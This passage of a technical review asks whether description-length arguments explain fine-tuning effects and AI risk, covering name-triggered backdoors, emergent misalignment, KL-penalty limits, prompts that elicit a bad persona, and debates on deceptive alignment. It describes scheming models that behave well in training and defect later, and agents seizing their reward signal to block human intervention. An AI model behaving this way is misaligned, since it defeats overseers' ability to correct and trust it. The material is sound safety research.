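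The worked example correctly predicts that clean examples will confine the trait to Michael. Without clean examples, the model showed the trait to almost nobody, whereas the worked example predicts that it would show the trait to everyone.

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression that repairs the prediction. In the poisoned data, the name always occurs together with the task, such as continuing a list of numbers. The model can therefore attribute the trait to the task, and ordinary conversation will not reveal it. Clean examples of the same task rule this out, leaving only the name. The predicted strength of the trait in conversations with Michael is

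L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The regression's penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, acts like imaginary examples without the trait, *a* of them for the task and *c* for the name. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c* because the task is a much larger part of each example than the name. With their illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples.

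The regression's penalty on squared coefficients is still a form of description length, because it equals the code length of the coefficients under a Gaussian prior, apart from a constant. The regression correctly implies that unrelated clean data will not help. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. But the repair depends on a rule limited to the task being shorter to describe than a general trait, while the explanation of emergent misalignment depends on the reverse. Either may be true in a given case, and the theory doesn't predict which.

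Two other results fall outside the regression. With enough examples, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from poisoned data alone, reaching 74.0% in one run with 100,000 examples. When Clarke and colleagues trained its adapters with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the usual optimiser, the model never answered in German. The starting model and the data were the same, so their description lengths alone can't explain the difference.

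### Characters and overlapping features

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, put much the same idea in words. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, since training makes the Assistant more like that character. The characters serve as hypotheses, and a character familiar from pre-training has a short description. Inoculation changes what the reply implies about the character. Similarly, praising a child for playing a bully in a school play is different from praising the child for bullying.

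The persona account gives some guidance, before an experiment, about which changes to a model will have short descriptions. A person who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, and one who uses obsolete bird names probably lives in the 19th century. The account has trouble explaining another result from Tan and colleagues, that training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused misalignment. An eccentric character seems to fit those data better than a malicious one. Marks and colleagues call the strict version of their view, in which fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of existing hypotheses, "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain.

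Part of the pattern can appear in a model without personas. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. It then classified 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. Adding correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. The classifier has no personas, so a contrast in the training data is enough to tie a behaviour to a trigger. The persona account is more useful for explaining why training on code affects answers about politics.

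*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) explains the spread of misalignment without any preference for short descriptions. A network represents more features than it has separate directions for, so the features overlap. Training that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours, some of which may be harmful. In several models, features linked to data that causes misalignment were closer to harmful features than features linked to other data were. Removing the training examples nearest to harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing random examples did. This result could also fit an explanation based on description length, since the removed examples may be the ones that a harmful character predicts best.

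Some of Nadaf's measurements support an account based on side effects. The first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones, but so did the first step on the teaching version, and the difference was only about 7% of the shared effect. Ordinary chat moved the model further in that direction than insecure code did, relative to step size. Most of the initial movement therefore had nothing to do with malicious intent.

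A stronger test would estimate the description length of each possible change before fine-tuning, then use those estimates to predict which change the model will learn. Prompt length gives a rough estimate. Tan and colleagues' general instruction to be malicious has six words, while their instruction to make subtle errors in code and remain helpful elsewhere has 38. The worked example has the same order, but a short English sentence need not correspond to a short change in the weights. A better method would be to compare the sizes of the smallest adapters that produce each behaviour, all trained with the same method.

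## Does a change of few bits limit how badly a model can behave?

A change that takes very few bits to describe can reverse a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that did this while the company was training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, on human ratings of its text. The researchers introduced the bug while reorganising the code. It flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured text the raters disliked. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else.

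A reversed reward on its own would normally have made the model write gibberish, but the error reversed the KL penalty too. The two reversals presumably cancelled out for the penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. The best policy under a KL penalty, derived earlier, has probabilities proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). With the reward reversed, they are proportional to π₀ · exp(−r/β), which is one character longer.

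The divergence from the starting model may not reveal the error either. Suppose the starting model gives a good reply and a bad one equal probability. Correct training raises the good reply to 90%, and reversed training raises the bad one to 90%. The KL divergence is 0.53 bits in both cases.

Counting the information in the human ratings would not limit how badly the model could behave, because the reversed reward contains exactly as much of that information as the original. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) expect that an agent maximising the negative of what people want would cause far worse outcomes than one maximising something unrelated. The GPT-2 model could produce such consistently bad text because the ratings had taught it what people dislike.

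### Rare behaviour

Averages give little weight to rare prompts. If one prompt in a million triggers a new behaviour, and encoding that reply takes 20 more bits with the old model's code than with the new model's, the average difference is only 0.00002 bits per reply.

If the code lengths of ordinary replies vary by about 10 bits, a tester would need 250 billion replies to reduce the random error in the average to 0.00002 bits. Comparing the two models on the same prompts removes most of this variation, but the tester still has to include a prompt that triggers the bad behavior. If one prompt in a million does, three million random prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would receive about a thousand such prompts a day.

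A model can therefore behave this way fairly often while staying within a limit on average divergence. If the limit is 2.65 bits per reply, the earlier figure for choosing the best of 16 samples, the model could show a 20-bit behaviour on about 13% of prompts.

KL divergence does limit how probable any particular outcome can become. If the parent model gives an outcome probability p and the new model is K bits away from it, the new model's probability q satisfies

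q ≤ (K + 1) / log₂(1/p)

A small divergence from the parent model protects against a bad outcome only if the parent makes that outcome extraordinarily improbable. An outcome that is impossible for the parent stays impossible, but a divergence of 3 bits can raise a probability of one in a million to as much as about 20%. To guarantee that the trained model's probability stays below one in a thousand, the parent's would have to be below 2^−4000.

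### Why a simple policy stays probable

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a parent trained to imitate people cannot make some bad outcomes improbable enough, even if it learns perfectly from its data. As the title suggests, the KL penalty is meant to keep an agent's behaviour close to that of someone trustworthy. Developers can't measure the distance from that person's behaviour directly, so they measure the distance from a model's predictions of that behaviour.

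An agent's divergence from the predictor can be very different from its divergence from people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a probability of 1/1,000. This adds only 0.0014 bits to the predictor's loss each time people do something else, so training hardly corrects it. An agent that takes the action with the same probability may have zero divergence from the predictor, but its divergence from people is infinite.

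The main theorem uses Solomonoff's predictor, in which each extra bit of program length halves the initial weight. Take any program that predicts human actions. A second program can copy the first until some event E happens, and from then on search for actions that earn a high reward and take them. The extra instructions have length

Δ = K(reward) + K(E) + K(target) + a constant

The target specifies how much reward to aim for, and the constant covers the search procedure. The second program starts with at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight. If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions about all the training data, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights.

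Every program in the mixture has a counterpart of this kind. When E happens, programs that predict reward-seeking therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. An agent that seeks reward from then on diverges from the predictor by at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues. If Δ is 200 bits and the agent takes a million actions, the divergence averages 0.0002 bits per action. The agent can also imitate people until E happens, which leaves all of its permitted divergence for afterwards.

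The total divergence stays fixed because the predictor learns from the agent's own actions. If the parent predicted English at every word regardless of the preceding words, the divergence would grow with each word of a French reply. A Bayesian predictor assigns a higher probability to more French after the first few French words, so nearly all the divergence comes from the switch to French.

The result is alarming only if a very high reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could take control of its own reward signal and prevent people from intervening. They also assume that the agent is capable enough to find a way to do this and that its budget exceeds Δ. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists within the budget, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, and the value of Δ for a real language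 model is unknown.

More training data may not help much. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. But their proof uses events such as the arrival of step number T, where T can be as large as 10^100. No real agent will run for that long, so the proof doesn't show that a simple new event will happen soon. Their practical example of self-driving cars is more persuasive, because the cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

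### A teacher who says nothing

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B, a pre-trained language model, play a student in written conversations of 256 tokens, and trained an agent to play the teacher. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. The same Mixtral model was also the parent, and the agent's design limited its divergence from the parent to 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) per conversation.

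The agents learned to produce empty turns. An empty turn from the teacher led to an empty turn from the student, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into a conversation. An agent used much of its budget on the first few, after which the parent gave further empty turns a higher probability, so they added little divergence. With 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it established the pattern of empty turns only some of the time.

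GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and chose the untrained model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases, and over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget. Divergence per token fell, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

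A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student, so the agent is probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can reach simple behaviour with little divergence. It does not test whether reward-seeking is simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned a reward. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

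The proposed remedy is a more cautious parent. A Bayesian predictor averages over all the plausible models of human behaviour, while the cautious parent assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. Suppose one plausible model assigns a probability of 0.95 to answering and 0.05 to silence, and another assigns 1 and 0. The cautious parent then assigns 0.95 to answering and 0 to silence, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.05.

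If the true model of human behaviour is among the plausible ones, no action is more probable under the cautious parent than it is for people. An agent's divergence from people then cannot exceed its divergence from the cautious parent, so limiting its divergence from the parent also limits its divergence from people. However, nobody knows how to compute such a parent for a language model, and it would also rule out useful actions that no person would take. An approximation based on several trained models would fail if the same possibility were missing from all of them.

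### How much evidence a prompt has to supply

In the theorem about reward-seeking, training uses up a budget of divergence to reach an improbable behaviour. A user may be able to reach one without any training, by writing a prompt that makes the model expect it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat an aligned model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

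P(text) = α · P_bad(text) + (1 − α) · P_good(text)

The weight α is small after alignment training, but a prompt changes the odds between the parts by Bayes' rule:

odds of bad to good = [α / (1 − α)] · [P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)]

Let α, the weight of the bad part, be 1/1,000, and let each sentence of the prompt be four times as probable under the bad part as under the good one. Each sentence then supplies 2 bits of evidence for the bad part. Five sentences make the odds about even, and ten make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad part. In general, it takes about log₂(1/α) bits of evidence to bring a behaviour with weight α to even odds. Lowering α to one in a million adds only five sentences to the prompt required, and choosing the best of 16 replies adds at most two.

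Wolf and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, as a stand-in for the bad part, and prompted the original with sentences the copy had written. Their fit to the measurements implied that about three sentences would be enough to change the original's behaviour, close to the number needed in practice. Putting the model's default safety prompt first delayed the change by about one sentence. Each sentence supplied about five times as much evidence to the chat model as to the pre-trained one. Alignment training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which shortens the prompt needed to produce it.

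Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture formula is a weak assumption. The strong assumptions are that the bad part keeps behaving badly after every prompt, and that each further sentence adds evidence for it. A model that makes each sentence harmful with an independent probability of 1/1,000 doesn't meet them. No prompt can raise that rate, because earlier sentences don't affect whether the next one is harmful. Developers can also train a model to recover from a bad start, as Qi and colleagues did.

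Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot extract the true parts from a real model, and that giving each sentence a single score simplifies what counts as bad behaviour. Their result is best read as a warning about behaviour that is rare but persists once it starts.

### When a small divergence does protect

A limit on divergence also limits the average damage, provided that extreme outcomes are rare enough under the parent. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if the true rewards of replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most

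σ√(2K)

The same proof works with the sign of the reward reversed, so the average reward cannot fall by more than this either. At 2 nats, it can fall by at most two standard deviations, even if a bug makes training favor the worst replies.

The limit fails if a few outcomes are far worse than a normal distribution allows. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand takes less than 0.01 bits of divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study a similar problem with errors in the reward in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If very large errors are too common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than its parent. They report that the reward models they measured did not appear to have such errors, but warn that future ones might.

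The standard evidence on faulty rewards comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion weights in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against a small model's scores, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed

R = d(a − bd), where d = √KL

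The constants a and b depend on the small reward model. The improvement peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve with a similar rise and fall.

Stopping at the right distance therefore prevents real damage. The KL penalty was no better than ending training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. They also note that a very small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

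How far a model can safely move depends on how much the developer knows about people's preferences. Aouad and colleagues recommend a limit on divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, so each doubling of the data allows about one more bit. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this pattern well. But a large reward model again stood in for people, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a model on the rewards.

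Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that a faulty reward does more harm the larger its errors and the weaker the KL penalty. Averaging several reward models reduces the harm if their errors differ. Averaging would not have helped with GPT-2, because the sign error was in the shared training code and would have reversed the average too.

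Training experiments also support the penalty, but they suggest a better reward can replace it. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty. Models trained on a reward model designed to avoid overestimating replies did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the parent model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the penalty works fairly well, but a different training constraint usually works better. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a model can follow a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward.

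How safe it is to stay close to the parent also depends on how safe the parent is. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent needs an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences to avoid catastrophe. If the agent has to stay close to a harmless starting policy, even a reward with very little of this information can lead to an improvement. But their starting policy is harmless because it encodes no knowledge of the world, like a robot with random weights that falls over and lies still, whereas a pre-trained language model was trained on a great deal of text about how to do harm.

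## Do complexity arguments show whether aligned or deceptive goals are simpler?

Two models can behave identically throughout training and still have different goals. One helps users because that is its goal, while the other has an unrelated long-term goal and works out that behaving well will get it through training so it can pursue that goal later. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment, or scheming. Emergent misalignment shows up in tests, but a competent deceptive model would pass them. Several writers have therefore tried to predict which model training will produce by asking which goal takes fewer bits to describe.

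### A long description or a short pointer

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that no short program can capture what people want from an AI. He considers an AI that is given a complete goal and learns nothing further from people. An acceptable goal would need a large amount of data, and an AI built to pursue a simple goal would not act acceptably. In other words, the Kolmogorov complexity of human values, K(human values), is large.

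A pre-trained model has learned a great deal about people from their writing, so the relevant length is K(human values | pre-trained model). This can be small even if Yudkowsky is right. Similarly, a novel may take millions of bits to write out, but a shelf mark of a few dozen bits can identify it in a library that owns a copy.

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes about a million parameters at most, or a millionth of the model. A deceptive model can't save those parameters by leaving out the concept of what its trainers want, because it needs that concept to act as they want. That leaves the size of the pointer, the part of the model that makes one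 of its concepts into its goal.

A pointer to a complex concept can be short. Carlsmith imagines a model that stores "pleasure" as concept number 15 in a list and "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, as number 125,355. The first number takes 4 bits to write in binary and the second takes 17, regardless of how many parameters the concepts themselves take up. The difference depends entirely on the order of the list, and he sees no clear reason why simpler concepts should come first.

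Finding the right concept to point to may be harder. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares the problem to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but can be a person who raises it. A model might similarly learn to do whatever a certain person says, or whatever a certain computer records as its instructions. Both goals match the intended one in most situations, and ruling them out takes more bits. The model's concept of what people want may also be inaccurate in unfamiliar situations, so even a correct pointer could lead to bad behaviour.

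### The case for deception

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the modern form of the worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They considered models that search for actions scoring highly on an internal objective, which may differ from the one used in training. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger divides the description of such a model into three parts:

total length = world model + search procedure + goal

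Hubinger compares only the models' goals, because every model that performs well on hard tasks needs about the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan. An internally aligned model contains a full description of what its trainers want. A corrigibly aligned model contains a pointer to what they want. A deceptive model needs only some long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and can work out the rest by planning. As the trainers' objective becomes more complicated, the description of either aligned model gets longer, while the description of the deceptive model stays the same length. Hubinger concludes that the deceptive model has the shortest description once the objective is complicated enough.

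The argument assumes that training finds roughly the same simple solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view, but he also expects deception in the alternative case, where early steps determine the result. He is less worried about pre-training alone because predicting text is a simple objective.

The one disadvantage of deception in Hubinger's analysis is that a deceptive model needs extra computation to work out, each time, that good behaviour serves its goal. A preference for fast programs would therefore favour aligned models, but Hubinger doubts that it would produce useful ones. In an experiment on translation, networks just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new text, and larger ones did better.

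The saving in length has a limit that Hubinger's comparison leaves out. Take any deceptive model that plays along perfectly, and add the instruction "always assume that training is still under way". If the model fully understands what its trainers want, as Hubinger assumes, it will now behave as they want everywhere. So, given the same world model W,

K(well-behaved model | W) ≤ K(deceptive model | W) + c

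where c is roughly the length of the added instruction. The new model still has the wrong goal, but it never acts on it. The shortest deceptive model can therefore be at most c bits shorter than the shortest well-behaved one, no matter how complicated human values are. Nobody knows how large c is for a real network.

### Are fifty bits a lot?

Carlsmith estimates that the difference in complexity is small. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts that could become goals. Strings of 50 bits are enough to give each concept a different label, so the average pointer to a concept in an efficient code takes at most 50 bits. If the intended goal has a pointer of average length and each bit takes one parameter, a deceptive goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith warns that the details of such an estimate could get tricky.

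Whether 50 bits are negligible depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds one explanation most convincing, which is that a simpler algorithm improves performance by leaving more parameters free for other uses. Fifty spare parameters would then make almost no difference. But under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a model's weight, so an advantage of 50 bits means odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects models this way. Hubinger also thinks the size of the gap matters a great deal. If training favours deception by 10 bits, developers might overcome it with a modest change to training, but 10,000 bits might force them to redesign the whole process.

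Carlsmith also points out that a schemer has to reason about the value of reward and about when to stop cooperating, which could take extra parameters. Hubinger replies that general planning ability is enough, since the model can work these things out as it runs without storing them in its weights. If this reasoning takes even 60 bits beyond what general planning needs, that cancels the schemer's whole simplicity advantage in Carlsmith's example.

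Taken literally, the simplicity argument also has the odd implication that a model's long-term goal would have nothing to do with its training tasks, because training would always find the shortest such goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins that ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, because hydrogen is the easiest concept to point to. He doubts this would happen. A defender could say that training shortens the pointers to whatever it makes important, such as gold, but training also makes the intended goal important, so that goal's pointer would get shorter too.

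### Counting goals

A related argument relies on the number of possible goals rather than their complexity. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a model to behave well in training, whereas few goals are what the developer intended. So, the argument goes, training will probably produce a schemer.

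Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show that similar reasoning gives the wrong answer about ordinary learning. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions, and the number of ways to answer them all while getting the examples right has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways get most other questions wrong, yet trained networks generalise. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Normal training doesn't find these networks, though their weights are often close to those it does find.

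Hubinger replies that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions, meaning complete lists of answers, because a short program can appear in many more forms than a long one. Suppose every program is 100 bits long and ignores any bits it doesn't need. If the rule for addition takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs add correctly. If a table of the training answers takes 70 bits, only 2³⁰ programs contain it. Among programs that fit the examples, the rule is then about 2⁵⁰ times as common as the table, so counting programs leads to the correct prediction that the network will generalise.

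This reply turns the counting argument into a simplicity argument. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay calls the two arguments "two sides of the same coin". If each of Carlsmith's 2⁵⁰ concepts takes a 50-bit pointer, the shortest deceptive goal is no shorter than the intended one. But if half the concepts would make the model deceptive when used as goals, those goals together have 2⁴⁹ times the weight of the intended goal. The specification "pick some long-term goal at random" is short even if each particular goal takes many bits to specify.

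The result depends heavily on the code. Suppose half the total weight goes to the 1,024 concepts that matter most in training, and the intended goal is one of them. Its pointer now takes 11 bits, one to select this group and ten to select the concept. If half the concepts in each group would still make the model deceptive, the odds in favour of deception fall from 2⁴⁹ to 2¹⁰. If deception also needs 20 bits of extra machinery, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1 against it. None of these numbers was measured in a real model.

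Belrose and Pope similarly object that if "simple" means short in a code that suits the training process, simple goals are more likely by definition, but intuition can't show which goals are simple. They also parody simplicity arguments by describing a network that fits the training data and gives the same answer to every other input, which they say looks simpler than generalising. The parody is weaker than their point about codes, because the network would have to store the training answers separately, which usually takes more bits than storing a general rule.

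They also argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks tend to behave like collections of shallower networks, which makes long chains of reasoning difficult, and they tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does. A schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly after noticing a subtle sign that nobody was watching. The argument about depth is weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Abrupt changes may still be hard to learn, but the backdoor experiments described earlier show that a single name can trigger a behaviour.

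A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gives an example of a goal that was easy to correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level, and it learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Other commenters reply that this agent could not have schemed, and that a model that could scheme could pass such tests with almost any goal. The example is therefore good evidence about current training methods on simple tasks, but weak evidence about a model that understands how it is being tested. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticisms remove a reason to expect scheming, but do not justify a probability that low.

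### How a change of language reverses the order

Even a correct measurement of two goals in bits would depend on the description language. Let θ be the weights of a pre-trained model. Suppose that in language U

K_U(intended goal | θ) = 60 bits

K_U(deceptive goal | θ) = 20 bits

so the deceptive goal is 40 bits shorter. Now define a language V in which the program "0" means the intended goal, and a "1" means that the rest of the program is in U. In this language

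K_V(intended goal | θ) = 1 bit

K_V(deceptive goal | θ) = 21 bits

The intended goal is now 20 bits shorter, although neither the model nor the goals have changed. If translating between two languages changes each length by at most t bits, it can change the difference between two lengths by up to 2t. A goal that is 40 bits shorter in one language is therefore guaranteed to be shorter in the other only if t is less than 20. The Python script for running a prompt in the task-complexity experiments took 3,704 bits, so translations between practical languages are likely to need far more than 20.

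Designing V to give the intended goal a short description is obviously cheating, but ordinary languages also describe some concepts more briefly than others. Japanese, for example, has a word for wabi-sabi, while English needs a phrase. Giving the program θ without counting its length doesn't settle which goal is simpler, because the program still has to specify how to find a concept in the weights. It could use a position in a list, a direction in the network's activations or an English sentence, and each method may rank the goals differently by length.

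Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses, which avoids rewriting its algorithm in an arbitrary programming language. This is closer to what training acts on, but he leaves open how to do the counting. Comparing the smallest adapters, as suggested earlier for fine-tuned behaviours, would give an answer for only one training method. Researchers would also need a way to check that the model had the goal and wasn't just acting as if it did.

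### The shortest explanation of behaviour

Checking for a goal is hard even with complete knowledge of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. They treat the person's behaviour, or policy π, as the product of a reward function R, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions:

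p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The AI observes only π, and for any reward function at all, some planner produces the same π. Suppose a student stays up late reading before every exam. A reasonable explanation is that she wants to pass but has trouble putting the book down. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations that fit equally well:

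| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the same actions whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She hates what she does and always chooses the worst option |

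A preference for short descriptions might be expected to rule these out, but it doesn't. Any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour can be run to produce π, so K(π) is at most a small constant more than K(p, R). Each degenerate pair can be built from π by a short program. Combining these two steps gives

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair that fits, including the shortest. The degenerate pairs are therefore all within c bits of the minimum. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. A person who competently pursues a goal and one who incompetently pursues its opposite have descriptions of nearly equal length. An AI that picked the wrong one would work against everything the person wanted.

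The proof requires a language in which these operations are short, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable language. The theorem fails in some other languages, such as one that encodes the right explanation as "0". They conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to specify which human judgements of rationality to use when they conflict, since these judgements differ between cultures and can change with the order of the questions.

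Their solution is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. A pre-trained model has been trained on many such judgements, so the reasonable explanation may be much shorter given the model than given a record of behaviour alone. The explanation would still need some bits to specify whose judgements to use.

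The theorem shows that a developer cannot discover a model's goals by finding the shortest explanation of its behaviour. The developer can also examine the model's weights and activations, which the theorem leaves out. The theorem does not show that deceptive goals have shorter descriptions than aligned ones, because it compares explanations of a single, completely known policy, whereas an aligned model and a deceptive one eventually behave differently.

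Belrose and Pope doubt that there is always a further fact about a system's goals beyond its behaviour. They see talk of goals as a way to classify patterns of behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, and answer that the frog's behaviour doesn't settle the matter because real representations are fuzzy. They argue that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters. This is reasonable if those situations include the ones the model will face after training, but the dispute about deception is over how the model will behave in them.

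### Is a character's opposite close by?

The reversal of signs also appears in an argument about chat models. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect*, argues that training a model to play a helpful character makes it easier to bring out the opposite character. The name comes from the Nintendo character Luigi and his villainous counterpart. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, such as honesty or politeness, each with a positive or negative sign. Concepts such as honesty take many bits to describe, while a sign takes perhaps one. This gives

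K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

Suppose a character has ten traits, each of which takes 1,000 bits to describe plus one bit for its sign. The whole description takes 10,010 bits. Once a model has this character, describing the character's complete opposite takes only an instruction to reverse every sign.

A short instruction probably can turn the helpful character into the villain, but the same instruction turns the villain back into the helpful character. Their descriptions must therefore have nearly the same length, so description length gives no reason to expect one character more than the other. Many other characters can also be specified by a short change to the original. Ten bits are enough to specify any combination of signs, including 1,022 characters that are neither the original nor its complete opposite.

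Nardo suspects that the relevant quantity is −log₂ P(X), which he calls semiotic complexity, where P(X) is the probability the model gives to character X. The earlier measurements all use this code length, so researchers can in principle estimate it. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* restates the claim in these terms. But the inequality can hold even when the model is very reliable. If describing the helpful character reduces the villain's code length from 40 bits to 10, the villain becomes about a billion times as probable but still appears in only about one in a thousand conversations.

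Nardo also conjectured that conversations tend to end with the model playing the villain. He reasoned that a villain can pretend to be helpful but a helpful character never acts badly, so one bad reply permanently rules out the helpful character. As evidence, he cited conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and never became polite again.

Commenters found a mistake in this reasoning. Suppose the helpful character always gives a good reply, the villain gives one half the time, and the two start out equally likely. Every good reply then doubles the odds in favour of the helpful character, so the chance of ever seeing a bad reply approaches 50%, the villain's initial probability, rather than 100%. Nardo conceded that his argument had been sloppy. Some commenters defended a weaker version, because a model with a limited context eventually loses the earlier evidence. If the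 context holds only the last 20 replies, the villain's probability never falls much below one in a million, and a bad reply would appear about once in two million replies. Nardo noted that even then the model could first get stuck in some other state, such as repeating one word.

One commenter asks whether the effect arises because specifying any trait makes its opposite easy to specify, or because stories are full of heroes with evil counterparts. To distinguish these explanations, a better test would give a model either a moral trait, such as honesty, or a neutral one, such as a preference for short sentences. Researchers could then measure how much the code length of the opposite trait falls, compared with that of an unrelated trait that was equally improbable beforehand. If short descriptions explain the effect, neutral opposites should become more probable too. If stories explain it,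 the effect should be stronger for moral traits and weaker in models trained on text without such plots.

Another commenter suggests training a model on the unwanted traits and then prompting it for their opposite. Ji and colleagues did something similar in their reversed experiment, where more training on negative film reviews made models easier to turn positive. The result is consistent with the idea that models can move easily between opposites in either direction, but the experiment did not test whether an opposite is easier to reach than an unrelated character.

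### Models that reason about their training

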